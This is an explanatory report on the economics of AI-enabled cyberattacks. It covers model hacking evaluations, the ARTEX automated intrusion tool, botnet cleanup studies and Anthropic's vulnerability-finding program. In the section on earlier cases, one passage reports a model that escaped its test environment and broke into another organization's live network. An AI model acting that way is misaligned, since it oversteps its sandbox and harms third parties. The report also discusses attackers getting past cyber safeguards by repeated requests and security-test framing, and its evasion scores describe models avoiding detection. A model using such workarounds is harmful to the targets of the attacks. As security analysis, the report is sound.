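GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Even the much easier network would take an expert an estimated 20 hours, which would cost $2,000 at an illustrative wage of $100 an hour.

These figures come from a test in which no security team was watching the network and a setup error gave the models a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains. AISI had raised a similar caveat about its April test, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. The model wasn't penalized for actions that would set off alarms, so AISI couldn't say for sure whether it would succeed against a well-defended system. Zero Energy's stronger controls partly resolved that doubt, but the test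 didn't show what happens when somebody responds to the alarms.

There is some evidence that the newest models are better than their predecessors at breaking into systems but no better at avoiding detection. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, found that the model succeeded at all the network attack tasks and all the tasks on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, while GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded at 94% and 85% respectively. On evasion, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and the older model 51%. Irregular judged that GPT-6 Astra could be a meaningful risk to real systems but did not see it succeed against fully hardened targets.

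The cost of finding a flaw has fallen even faster. Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* describes a test of seven publicly available models on one critical flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. The flaw wasn't in the models' training data. In an early attempt, the best model ran for 25 hours, at a cost of $350, without finding it. In July 2026 a model found it for $43, and in September another found it in 13 minutes for $4.24. Xint sells AI tools that find vulnerabilities, and the test covered a single flaw that the testers already knew was there. Finding a flaw is also only the start of an attack. But it is a fixed cost of a scalable attack, because someone who pays once to find a flaw in a popular browser can then threaten everyone who uses it.

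The $168 is a cost per target, so it belongs in the break-even calculation. An attacker who spends $168 on each network and gets paid one time in 100 needs $16,800 from each paying victim to break even. That rules out nearly all households as targets, but many mid-sized companies could pay it. The true cost would be higher, because the $168 covers only the use of the model, and a criminal also has to gain initial access, negotiate the ransom and launder the money.

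### When criminals get the same abilities

Criminals can't simply buy the unrestricted models that AISI tested. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's tests of attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every request were an independent attempt, an attacker who made eight would still have about an even chance of getting at least one through. But OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky, so later attempts should be harder. A complete intrusion also takes many requests.

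Attackers can avoid this by using open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately, so no company can watch what users do or cut them off. The Decoder reports that on 70 of the AI Security Institute's cyber tasks, two such models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the best closed models from four to five months earlier. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the lag in 2025 at six to ten months.

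If the shorter lag applied to GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched in mid-November, anyone could download a model equally capable of attacks around April 2027. It may take longer, because the gap is wider on simulated networks than on short tasks, and the institute warns that its figures don't predict whether open-weight models will reproduce the more recent jumps in ability. But even a year is short for an organization that takes years to replace old software.

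An attacker doesn't need the best model either. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) argues that testing models on their own understates the danger, which increasingly comes from the whole system of model, tools and autonomy. Booz Allen, a consultancy that does cyber work for the US government, uses this argument to call for more spending, but events have supported the argument.

### AI in real intrusions

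ARTEX, the tool that has worried governments most this autumn, is a free program that lets any language model carry out most of an intrusion from a goal written in plain words. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) describes the FBI's November 13 warning about it. The program appeared in August. Its developer disclaimed responsibility for crimes committed with it and took it down in October, but copies and a commercial version are still in circulation. Researchers found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet, and the number of installations is probably much higher.

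In some of the intrusions, attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours, and they needed little technical skill. The FBI examined attackers' installations and found that they mostly used models from the DeepSeek Flash family, because these are capable, cheap and apparently help with anything described as a security test. So attackers were choosing models based on value for money, as Herley would expect.

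Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), which reprints the FBI's text, reports that attacks on South Korean financial institutions exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people. It also reports that a compromise of a backup service run by ConnectWise, which sells IT management software, led to attempted sign-ins at more than 2,250 of its customers' systems and others downstream. Microsoft attributed the ConnectWise attack to hackers backed by the Chinese state, so that attack may not have needed to make a profit.

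Amazon's investigators found a case that complicates the argument about turning access into money. Greig reports that the attackers stole credentials for AI services and used them to run the AI that searched for more credentials. They needed no money mules or buyers for this part of the business. Each success gave them AI access for the next round of attacks, which also lowered their cost per target.

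On December 5 the FBI followed up with *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026), whose title refers to what most people call AI. It describes ARTEX as one example of a wider shift toward largely automated attacks, with campaigns since at least October against government, law enforcement and other critical sectors. The attacks often exploit several minor configuration mistakes in sequence, and they move so fast that the FBI advises organizations to let software cut off stolen credentials and infected machines immediately and have people review the decision afterward.

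Booz Allen's overview lists earlier cases too. One is a spying campaign that Anthropic reported in autumn 2025 and described as almost entirely AI-run. In another, in July 2026, a model escaped its test environment and broke into another organization's live network. Google reported a further case in May 2026, in which criminals had used AI to develop a zero-day, an attack on a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about.

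### Old weaknesses and old capabilities

Skeptics have a decent case that AI-enabled attacks are less new than they sound. Martin reported in November that, according to the NCSC, the tools AI agents use give a typical attacker no new capability, and standard good practice would prevent nearly everything the NCSC has seen. The NCSC also finds the agents noisy and so easy to detect, although future tools might be stealthier. Over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests, but Martin notes that most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials.

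Attacks were also slow to increase. By late September, software makers had been issuing patches at record rates for months, but attacks had not risen comparably. On November 3, according to Martin, experts had yet to see a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC described a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. These statements can all be true if attackers are mostly exploiting old weaknesses rather than the newly discovered ones. But "marked rise" doesn't specify the size of the increase, which could turn out to be modest.

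Skeptics can add that the major states could presumably already break into a network like Zero Energy. They have skilled staff and large budgets, and their intelligence agencies don't need intrusions to be profitable on average. A company targeted by such an agency was in danger before AI and still is.

These points are good evidence against the idea that AI has invented a new kind of attack, but they offer less reassurance. Most people were safe because attacking them wasn't worth anyone's time, not because attackers lacked a way to do it. An old weakness that nobody would spend $20 to exploit becomes dangerous when exploiting it costs $1, even if a spy agency could have exploited it all along. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) similarly expects AI to make attackers faster, more efficient and able to work at a larger scale without changing their goals.

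The noise matters more, because an attack that sets off every alarm works much less well against a firm that responds within minutes than against one where nobody checks the alarms until after the weekend. As long as AI attackers stay noisy, the gap in risk between well-run and badly run organizations should widen.

### Which attacks have moved toward the weakest link

The biggest change is inside individual organizations with enough money or data to be worth attacking. Human intruders got tired, or moved on after trying the obvious things. AI agents search exhaustively, and the NCSC warns that they can take just minutes to find a forgotten key that might have gone unnoticed for years. For these organizations, the worst-protected system now matters much more than before, unless there is another layer of defense behind it.

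Attacks through suppliers have changed too. The FBI found that ARTEX agents can map which organizations trust each other and then compromise the weak ones. Supplier attacks are the closest that separate firms come to a weakest-link game, but it is not a pure one because customers can still defend themselves. The 2,250 sign-ins in the ConnectWise case were attempts, and a customer's own protections could have stopped them.

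When firms have no such connection, cheap attacks do more harm than in the weakest-target game, because an attacker who pays $1 per target has no reason to attack only the weakest firm. Any firm that is both weak and worth robbing can expect an attack, whatever the others do, so it has a strong reason to buy an AI defender.

The need to make a profit still protects people whose accounts are hard to turn into cash, and it protects nearly everyone from attacks that require the attacker to be nearby, such as reading a password over someone's shoulder. Finding the dogs' names is now a borderline case. If AI could find each name for five cents, a million of them would cost $50,000. A thief would recover that by emptying 25 bank accounts of $2,000 each, provided the banks didn't reverse the transfers.

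## What do botnets show about the harm insecure machines do to others?

Even if a household has nothing worth stealing, an attacker can use its devices against somebody else. A botnet is a set of compromised devices that an attacker controls remotely and uses this way. Researchers have counted the machines in botnets since the 2000s and have studied several ways to clean them up. Their work provides some of the best evidence on how much one owner's poor security harms others.

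### How attackers build a botnet and make money from it

Mirai, a botnet that appeared in 2016, recruited home routers, cameras and video recorders by guessing their passwords. Each infected device scanned the internet for others that accepted remote logins and tried common default passwords on them. When a password worked, the device reported it to the attacker's server, and another server installed Mirai on the new device, which began scanning too. Slides presented to NANOG, an association of network operators, outline this process.

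The attacker sends orders to the devices through control servers. The best-known use of a botnet is a distributed denial-of-service attack, or flood, in which all the devices send traffic to one target until it can no longer serve its real users. Operators can sell floods to people who have a grudge against the target. In August 2025 Krebs on Security, a news site that the Mirai botnet had once knocked offline, reported the arrest of a 22-year-old Oregon man suspected of running Rapper Bot, the botnet behind a flood-for-hire service.

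Operators also rent out infected devices as residential proxies, which make a customer's traffic appear to come from an ordinary home. Krebs on Security reported that proxies from Aisuru, the largest botnet of 2025, were being used to collect data on a large scale for AI projects. Companies that copy websites in bulk use the proxies to avoid detection.

Device owners often notice none of this. Verstegen (2019), in a thesis written with help from the Dutch internet provider KPN, observes that home users often fail to detect or remove Mirai. The attacks mainly harm their targets and the networks that carry the traffic.

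Suppose floods from 500,000 devices do $100 million of damage a year, or $200 per device, and an owner can secure one with an hour's work worth $30. That work prevents damage worth almost seven times its cost. But if the damage falls evenly on a billion internet users, the owner's share of that $200 is far less than a cent.

### Which game each stage resembles

A botnet involves several games at once:

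| Stage | What decides the outcome | Closest game |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiting devices | How hard each device is to break into | Weakest target, but with many victims |
| Flooding a target | How many insecure devices there are | Total effort |
| Finding a home for control servers | The hosting company least willing to act on complaints | Weakest link |
| Seizing control servers | The most capable team of defenders | Best shot |

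Attackers recruit devices that are easy to compromise and leave the rest alone, as in the weakest-target game. But scanning takes so little effort that they take every easy device instead of only the easiest one. An owner who sets a good password keeps the device out of the botnet without diverting many attacks to neighbors, because attackers would have scanned the neighbors' devices anyway.

In a flood, the devices' traffic adds up, whereas in a weakest-link game one insecure device would be enough to leave everyone exposed. Suppose a botnet of 500,000 devices sends 30 terabits (30 trillion bits) per second, roughly the size of the largest flood Krebs on Security had reported by October 2025. Each device contributes an average of 60 megabits per second, so a household that secures its camera shrinks the flood by 0.0002%.

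The damage doesn't shrink in proportion to the traffic. If a target can absorb 10 terabits per second, securing half the devices behind a 30-terabit flood still leaves 15, which is enough to take the target offline. The target is safe only once two-thirds of the devices are secured. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *DDoS attacks can knock services offline before links reach capacity* that floods can take services down before their connections are full, so the target's real limit can be lower than 10.

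### A few internet providers have most of the infected machines

A total-effort game is less discouraging if a few organizations can influence many of the machines. In *The Role of Internet Service Providers in Botnet Mitigation*, van Eeten, Bauer and colleagues (2010) tested whether internet providers had this influence. They used a spam trap, an internet domain that had never sent or received real email. Between 2005 and 2008, about 138 million internet addresses contacted it. Botnets sent an estimated 80% to 90% of all spam at the time, so these addresses roughly showed where the infected machines were.

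The researchers matched the addresses to 200 providers in 40 countries. Ten providers accounted for about 30% of the world's spam sources, and 50 accounted for over half. Adding the other 150 raised the share by only eight percentage points. If the top 50 had halved the number of infected machines on their networks, the worldwide total would have fallen by more than a quarter. In a weakest-link game, progress at those 50 would achieve nothing unless the thousands of other providers also acted.

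The number of infected machines also typically differed by a factor of about 100 between providers of similar size. Even within the United States or Germany, it differed by a factor of ten or more. Providers in the same country faced the same laws and similar markets, which suggests they had a lot of freedom to decide how hard to try to reduce infections. Large providers had more infections in total than small ones, but slightly fewer relative to their size.

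Providers had the power to act but didn't use it much. Van Eeten and colleagues describe a provider with more than four million customers that contacted about 1,000 of them a month about infections. If just 1% of its customers had an infected machine, contacting all 40,000 at that rate would have taken more than three years, even with no new infections.

Counting internet addresses is an imperfect way to count machines, because several machines can share one address and one machine can have many addresses over time. Van Eeten and colleagues therefore checked their results against spam volume and daily counts, and found the same patterns. They also warn that not all cybercrime is as concentrated as botnets are. "Bulletproof" hosting companies, which ignore complaints about criminal customers, thrive because a criminal needs only one of them.

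The later infections of household devices were also mostly on consumer networks. *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) examined about 96 million addresses from which Mirai had scanned the internet between January 2016 and April 2018. Almost 88% belonged to consumer broadband providers.

### Floods that also hurt the networks they came from

Antonakakis, April and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, followed Mirai for seven months using decoy devices, internet-wide scans, traffic sent to unused addresses and victims' logs. eSecurity Planet's *New Research Sheds Light on the Mirai Botnet* reports their estimates of its size:

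| Date | Infected devices |
|---|---|
| After the first 20 hours, August 2016 | Nearly 65,000 |
| End of September 2016 | 200,000–300,000 |
| End of November 2016 | 600,000 |
| End of February 2017 | About 100,000 |

Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam together had 41.5% of the Mirai infections, but the targets could be anywhere. According to Cloudflare's *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet*, the hosting company OVH reported floods of traffic exceeding one terabit per second, the largest on public record at the time. Antonakakis and colleagues concluded that beginners' techniques can compromise enough cheap devices to threaten even some of the best-defended targets. This is strong evidence that other people's insecurity can harm a careful organization, but the attacks took hundreds of thousands of insecure devices.

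In October 2025 Krebs on Security reported a brief flood from the Aisuru botnet of nearly 30 terabits per second, about 30 times the size of the OVH floods. Cloudflare's *Aisuru botnet* describes attacks that reach full strength almost instantly and last only 30 to 70 seconds, which leaves little time for a person to respond. Tarre (2026) reported in *Arelion says Aisuru drives one third of DDoS traffic* that Arelion, which runs a global internet backbone, attributed about a third of the flood traffic on its network to Aisuru. Arelion estimated that the botnet had more than 500,000 devices.

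These floods have also damaged the networks that host the infected devices. Krebs on Security reported that most of Aisuru's firepower came from devices on American providers such as AT&T, Comcast and Verizon. Steven Ferguson, whose company's flood-protection service was one of Aisuru's targets, reported seeing 500 gigabits of attack traffic leave through Comcast alone, according to SC Media. He said this much outgoing traffic would slow other services for the provider's customers. According to ThaiCERT, Thailand's cyber emergency team, Aisuru can send more than four billion packets per second, enough to crash the processing cards in large routers.

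So customers' insecure devices now harm their providers too, which gives providers more reason to act than when the main problem was spam. Providers can also find the devices easily. ThaiCERT notes that Aisuru can't fake its traffic's source addresses, so a provider can trace an attack back to the customer. The devices' owners still have little reason to act, because a flood that lasts a minute may only slow their own connection slightly.

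### Quarantine works better than email

An internet provider that finds an infected customer can message them or cut off their connection until they deal with the problem. Çetin and colleagues compared these options in a trial with a European provider that had several million customers. From November 2017 to April 2018, they randomly assigned customers with Mirai infections to three groups.

The provider quarantined the first group, limiting these customers to 41 approved domains for services such as webmail, online banking and security tools. When they tried to browse elsewhere, they saw a page that explained the infection and how to remove it. They could restore the connection themselves by filling in a form about what they had done to remove the infection. The second group received the same information by email only, and the provider told the third group nothing for 14 days.

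| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median time infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Email only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| No notice | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |

About three quarantined customers were still infected after two weeks, compared with 11 of those who received no notice. The difference over the 14 days was statistically significant, but the groups were too small to estimate its size precisely. Email had no detectable effect. The researchers interviewed 16 people in the email group, and only eight remembered getting the message.

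Most infections in the group that heard nothing also disappeared, partly because restarting a device removes Mirai from its memory. This makes the quarantine's effect on the final cleanup rate look modest, but shorter infections also shrink a botnet. If 100 devices a day become infected and each stays infected for 66 hours, about 275 are infected at any moment. If each stays infected for 26 hours, the number falls to about 108. (This treats the medians as if they applied to every device, so it is only a rough guide.)

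Quarantine seems to have worked because it got people's attention, not because the advice was good. The researchers rewrote the provider's instructions to make them clearer, but found no significant improvement over the old version. About a third of the quarantined customers reported running antivirus software on their computers, which doesn't help an infected camera. But about 40% of the quarantined customers disconnected a device, compared with 7.5% of those who got only an email.

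It is harder to say how long the effect lasts. The researchers watched for another 21 days after the first 14 and treated any customer who reappeared as still infected. They also followed 97 customers whom the provider had quarantined before the trial. Only five showed another infection over the next five months, but the researchers had no similar group of unquarantined customers for comparison over that period. They couldn't explain why so few devices were reinfected when six of seven vulnerable devices in their laboratory caught Mirai again, on average within an hour of a restart.

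Quarantine also costs the provider money, while most of the benefit goes to others. About half of the quarantined customers called the help desk. Some who ran small businesses on their home connections lost income. Çetin and colleagues report that only a fraction of providers had a quarantine system, and suggest that governments may need to make providers partly liable for infections on their networks. Even this provider acted only on infections reported to it by an outside organization, about a tenth of those the researchers could see.

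### A national campaign with no visible effect

The best evidence on national cleanup campaigns is discouraging. Conficker, a worm that appeared in November 2008, infected Windows computers through a flaw that Microsoft had just patched. By January 2009, about a third of Windows machines still lacked the patch. Defenders took over the addresses the worm contacted for instructions, and the attackers eventually abandoned it. But millions of computers stayed infected and kept trying to contact those addresses.

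These contacts allowed Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, to follow the cleanup in 62 countries from February 2009 to September 2014. With the attackers gone, the decline mostly reflected what owners, providers and software companies did. After the peak, which came around the end of 2010 in most countries, the number of infected machines roughly followed an exponential curve:

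infections after t weeks = H × e^(−γt)

H is the number at the peak, and γ (gamma) is the weekly rate of decline. The median country had a γ of 0.009, a fall of 37% a year. At that rate, half of the infected machines remain after a year and a half, and a quarter after three years.

Several countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia, ran campaigns that passed infection data to internet providers and helped owners clean their machines. Asghari and colleagues compared these countries with the rest of the 62 countries they studied and found no sign of faster cleanup. The p-value was 0.54, so if the campaigns made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large more than half the time. In many countries, Conficker disappeared more slowly than the old versions of Windows it infected, so its victims were apparently less likely than other people to replace their computers.

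This was not a randomized trial, and it covered so few campaigns that it could have missed a modest effect. Much of Germany's response to Conficker also came before its national center opened. Providers may have ignored Conficker because the attackers had lost control of it, but even then the campaigns failed to get them to act. The result is consistent with the trial at the European provider, where telling people about an infection did little unless the provider also cut off their connection.

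Ignoring the leftover machines was probably a mistake, because they remained vulnerable to other attackers. About 15% of the addresses that Asghari and colleagues linked to GameOver Zeus, a newer botnet, also appeared in the Conficker data. The overlap was 6% when they compared addresses day by day, which reduces errors from machines that change addresses.

Finland is a more hopeful case. Its government and main providers had run a system for notifying owners and cleaning machines since 2005, and its infection rates were low for years. Asghari and colleagues credit the system, but one country's success can't show how much of the result came from the system rather than from other things about Finland.

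### Taking control away from the attackers

Seizing a botnet's control servers can stop an attack much faster than cleaning up the infected devices. If the devices can't receive orders, the attack can stop without their owners doing anything. One capable team can therefore protect everyone, as in a best-shot game.

Conficker's designers made the botnet difficult to take down. Every day, each infected machine generated a list of 250 internet domains and tried to contact them for instructions. The attackers needed to register only one of these domains, while defenders had to block them all, so blocking them was itself a weakest-link game. An international working group that included Microsoft and internet registries mostly succeeded, but small errors on two occasions in March 2009 let the attackers update part of the botnet.

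The new version generated 50,000 domains a day across more than 100 top-level domains (endings such as .com). If defenders had a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing to block each domain, their chance of missing at least one on a given day would be about 0.25% with 250 domains and 39% with 50,000. They also needed cooperation from many more registries, any of which could leave some domains unblocked.

The lapse hurt some of the computers' owners too. In April 2009 the attackers used the updated machines to sell fake antivirus software for $50 to $100, and nearly a million people bought it. An infection can therefore harm owners more than they realize, even if the machine seems to work normally.

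Defenders who take control of a botnet often lose it later. Asghari and colleagues describe the effort against GameOver Zeus as a tug of war, because attackers can find a way to reconnect to machines that are still infected. Mirai could also survive a seizure because its author had published the code in September 2016, which let anyone start a new version. Antonakakis and colleagues found that different versions competed for the same vulnerable devices. Seizing one version's servers left those devices available to the others.

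The most recent large takedown has had mixed results. In late March 2026, police from several countries acted against Aisuru and Kimwolf, then the two largest botnets. CNews' *Ликвидация ботнетов Aisuru и Kimwolf не позволила улучшить ситуацию с DDoS-атаками* (2026) reported in June that the DDoS situation in Russia had not improved. The finding comes from StormWall, which sells protection against floods and so benefits when customers stay worried. Woollacott's *‘Attackers are steering their botnets with greater precision and control’* (2026) reported in September that police action had made a difference, but that huge botnets and hijacked cloud servers had made floods more intense.

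Counts of attacks don't show how many floods there would have been if the police had left Aisuru and Kimwolf alone. *Massive surge in high-capacity DDoS attacks* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Netscout, a network security company, recorded more than 9.1 million floods worldwide in the first half of 2026. *Hackers Launch Over 18 Million DDoS Attacks in Three Months, Cloudflare Reports* (Divya, 2026) says that Cloudflare stopped 18.2 million in the third quarter alone. The companies see different traffic, so the difference between their figures doesn't mean that attacks suddenly increased.

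The size of individual floods is a better guide to the danger for a well-defended target. *Терабит в секунду — это уже норма* ("A terabit per second is now the norm"; Antipov, 2026) reported in August that Cloudflare had recorded more than 930 extremely powerful floods in half a year. In 2016, a flood of one terabit per second set a record.

### Making devices safe before anyone buys them

Quarantine and takedowns deal with devices that are already infected. A manufacturer can prevent many infections at once by giving each device its own password, turning off remote logins and installing patches automatically. This doesn't require millions of owners to understand the problem, but it does little for insecure devices already in people's homes that can't receive updates.

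In laboratory tests by Çetin and colleagues, Mirai reinfected every device except a camera that still accepted its default password. The camera refused all logins for 30 minutes after a failed attempt, and Mirai's rapid guessing kept triggering this lockout, so the camera stayed clean for the 48 hours of the test. A patient attacker could probably have got in eventually, but this design choice was enough to stop an automated scan.

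Indirect evidence suggests that automatic updates reduce infections. Asghari and colleagues found that software piracy rates and levels of digital development explained 78% of the variation between countries in how widespread Conficker became among users of vulnerable versions of Windows. At the same level of digital development, countries with high piracy had about 5.5 times as many infections per user at the peak as countries with low piracy. People with unlicensed copies of Windows often turn off updates because they fear an update will disable the software.

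This is a correlation between countries, so other differences could explain part of it. The timing of updates also matters. Conficker turned off Windows updates and several antivirus products once it was on a machine, so a patch that could have kept the worm out might never get installed if it arrived afterward. No study here compares safer defaults with quarantine, but safer defaults require nothing of the owner, who benefits least from security. Manufacturers may not act either unless the law requires it, since the floods don't cost them anything.

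### How much of this applies to AI-enabled attacks

Mirai and Conficker spread by repeating a few techniques, while AI-enabled attackers can vary theirs. The low reinfection rate among the quarantined customers is therefore weak evidence of how often their devices would be reinfected if an attacker kept looking for new ways in.

AI may also help attackers recruit devices by finding new flaws. In March 2018 the Hajime botnet almost immediately doubled in active devices after adding one new exploit. If attackers could find such exploits every week, cleanup would have to be much faster just to keep botnets the same size. Manufacturers could use AI to find the same flaws first, but a cheap camera whose maker no longer issues patches would stay vulnerable.

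AI does less to increase the traffic from each device, because that depends mainly on the speed of its internet connection. Attackers can still use AI to coordinate devices and change tactics during a flood. In *Netscout doubles DDoS defense capacity to counter AI-driven botnets*, Kerner (2026) reported in July that Netscout was doubling its filtering capacity to 33 terabits per second. Netscout sells this service, so its account of the AI threat is partly marketing. But the doubling implies that its previous capacity was well below the October 2025 flood of nearly 30 terabits per second, so it had reason enough to expand.

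The total-effort result applies to attacks that get stronger with each extra machine, such as floods and spam, but not to an AI agent that breaks into a hospital to steal its records. That agent needs one way in, and hijacking another 100,000 cameras wouldn't weaken the hospital's defenses. Insecure home devices could still help the attacker by serving as proxies, because the hospital can't easily block traffic that seems to come from its own patients' neighborhoods.

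Owners have little incentive to secure their devices, with or without AI. Someone whose camera is used in a flood attack bears almost none of the damage, whether a simple script or a frontier model guessed the password. AI could strengthen the incentive if attackers used it to search the rest of the home network for bank details or private photos, which used to take too much human effort to be worthwhile. But owners would respond only if they knew about the danger, and many of the people in these studies didn't know they had an infected device.

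AI might help more by making cleanup cheaper for providers. It could answer quarantined customers' calls and work out which device is infected, which the provider in the trial couldn't tell them. But better advice alone is unlikely to be enough, because clearer instructions made no detectable difference and half of the email recipients interviewed didn't remember receiving any instructions.

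## Can a few strong defenders protect everyone by repairing shared software?

Many products share the same code. Billions of devices, for example, use a free encryption library called wolfSSL. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company's Claude Mythos Preview model found a flaw in wolfSSL that year that would have let an attacker run a convincing fake of a bank's website. The people who maintain wolfSSL had to write the repair only once.

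Shared software is the best case for central defense because one capable team can do the difficult part of a repair for all its users. Cleaning up botnets, by contrast, was hard partly because millions of device owners had to do something that mostly benefited other people.

Three things have to happen before the repair protects anyone. Somebody has to find the flaw, the maintainers have to confirm it and write a patch, and each machine has to install the patch. As a rough guide, the shares multiply:

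share of flaws closed on a typical machine = share found × share repaired × share installed

Suppose defenders find 90% of the flaws, maintainers repair 12% of those, and 80% of machines install each patch. Only 8.6% of the flaws are then closed on a typical machine. A perfect flaw-finder would raise this to just 9.6%, while repairing half of the flaws would raise it to 36%. (The 12% is close to a real figure, and the other two are made up. The formula also treats all flaws as equally dangerous, although maintainers can repair the worst ones first.)

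### Finding flaws is close to a best-shot game

Once one team has found a flaw, a second team that finds it adds almost nothing, so the strongest searcher matters most. For example, OpenSSL, another widely used encryption library, announced 12 previously unknown flaws in January 2026, all found by an AI system from the company AISLE. Three of them dated from 1998 to 2000, and two decades of audits, including some by Google, had missed them. By the company's account, quoted in Bruce Schneier's *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (2026), AISLE also found 13 of the 14 OpenSSL flaws that received 2025 entries in CVE, the public catalog of known vulnerabilities.

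Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, is a much larger attempt. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organizations to search their own software. It also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Within about a month, the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

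The best-shot description fits a single flaw better than a whole program. An attacker needs only one flaw that the defenders missed, and different searchers miss different ones. If two teams each find 80% of a program's flaws independently, together they find 96%, so the second team still helps. In practice, their finds overlap. By November, Anthropic had marked 1,654 of the 7,349 entries in its public list of findings as duplicates, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, argues that the longer a finding waits, the more likely somebody else is to get to it first. Some of those other searchers could be attackers.

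### How many of the flaws have maintainers patched?

Anthropic publishes a dashboard of the flaws it has reported to open-source projects. In the mailing-list post *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, Coopersmith (2026) points out that "disclosed" on the dashboard means Anthropic has told the maintainers, not the public. The May figures come from that post, and the later figures are Anthropic's most recent (Anthropic, 2026).

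| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects with disclosed flaws | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws disclosed to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws that Anthropic knows maintainers have patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Flaws disclosed without a known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Although the share of flaws patched doubled, the number waiting for a patch tripled. Between the two dates, Anthropic disclosed about 149 flaws a week and maintainers patched about 23. At that patching rate, the November backlog would take nearly four years to clear even if Anthropic reported no more flaws.

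In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Many of the reports were recent, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and the people who handle reports were already overloaded. The first reason is now much weaker. Software makers usually get 90 days to fix a flaw before its finder publishes it. More than five months after May 22, the 629 patches would cover only 39% of the flaws Anthropic had disclosed by that date, even if every patch was for one of those flaws.

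The dashboard leaves out many repairs. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, notes that it doesn't count those that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco make to their own software. Mozilla alone made 271 repairs, nearly three times the 97 patches on the May dashboard.

Other omissions make the program look better than it is. A patch counts as soon as the maintainers release it, whether or not anyone has installed it. *About this dashboard* also counts every patch that came after Anthropic sent its report, so someone else's report may have prompted some of them.

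The 5,087 disclosures also include false alarms. Outside security firms checked 1,862 of the reports first, but Anthropic sent the other 3,225 straight to maintainers, sometimes because the maintainers had asked for everything. If half of those unchecked reports were wrong, there would be about 3,474 real flaws, and maintainers would have patched 18% of them instead of 12%, which is still low.

Nobody knows the true rate of false alarms. The outside firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, but they reviewed only 17% of the total. The false alarm rate was much higher for Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer tool curl. By early November he had assessed 34 of the 45 reports Anthropic sent him, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). Of those 34, 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were real but minor.

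VulnCheck counts only 217 fixes. Cornelißen attributes the gap between 217 and 629 to different counting methods. Anthropic's public list marks 217 findings as fixed, while the 629 includes every disclosed flaw for which maintainers have since released a fix. VulnCheck also found 442 CVE records that credit Anthropic, which suggests that 217 is too low. The lower count grew by only 15 between early September and early November, while Anthropic added almost 12,000 findings, but Anthropic updates the list in infrequent batches.

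### Is there something wrong with the data?

Schneier was more suspicious in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (June 2026). He wrote that almost none of the flaws had been patched, that there was "something fishy about the data", and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it while withholding the details.

Overloaded volunteers would be enough to explain the slow repairs, so the figures alone aren't grounds for suspicion. The complaint about evidence is harder to answer. Anthropic has a good reason to keep unrepaired flaws secret, because attackers could use the details to break in. It tries to compensate by publishing a hash of each finding, which is a code calculated from the text. If Anthropic later publishes the details, anyone can recalculate the code and confirm that the text hasn't changed.

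But a hash can't show whether an unpublished flaw is real or serious. For most of the 4,458 flaws without a known patch, outsiders still have to rely on Anthropic's claims. Claude's severity ratings call for caution, since an analysis cited by Cornelißen found that Claude rated 91.5% of its findings as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

### Why cheaper flaw-finding doesn't make repair much cheaper

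Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, argue that the main constraint is now the capacity to check, repair and release. "Bugonomics" is their word for the economics of finding and fixing flaws. They divide the cost of a search campaign into five parts:

C_total = C_G + C_V + C_I + C_R + C_T

C_G is the cost of finding possible flaws, C_V is the cost of checking them, and C_I is the cost of showing what an attacker could do with them. C_R covers preparing a repair and its tests, and C_T covers the maintainers' work to set priorities and to review and release the repair. AI has cut C_G the most. It can help with the other steps, but people still do much of that work.

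An earlier search of Firefox with Claude shows how this affects the total. Anthropic submitted 112 reports, and 22 of them turned out to be vulnerabilities. Pesoli and colleagues didn't have the actual costs, so they tried a range of plausible ones. Near the middle of that range for checking and at the top for searching, the search costs $20,000, and an expert spends an hour on each report at $200 an hour:

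- With these costs, checking comes to $22,400, and each confirmed flaw costs about $1,930 before anyone repairs it.
- If AI made the search free, each confirmed flaw would still cost about $1,020.
- If cheap AI produced ten times as many reports of the same quality, checking them would cost $224,000.

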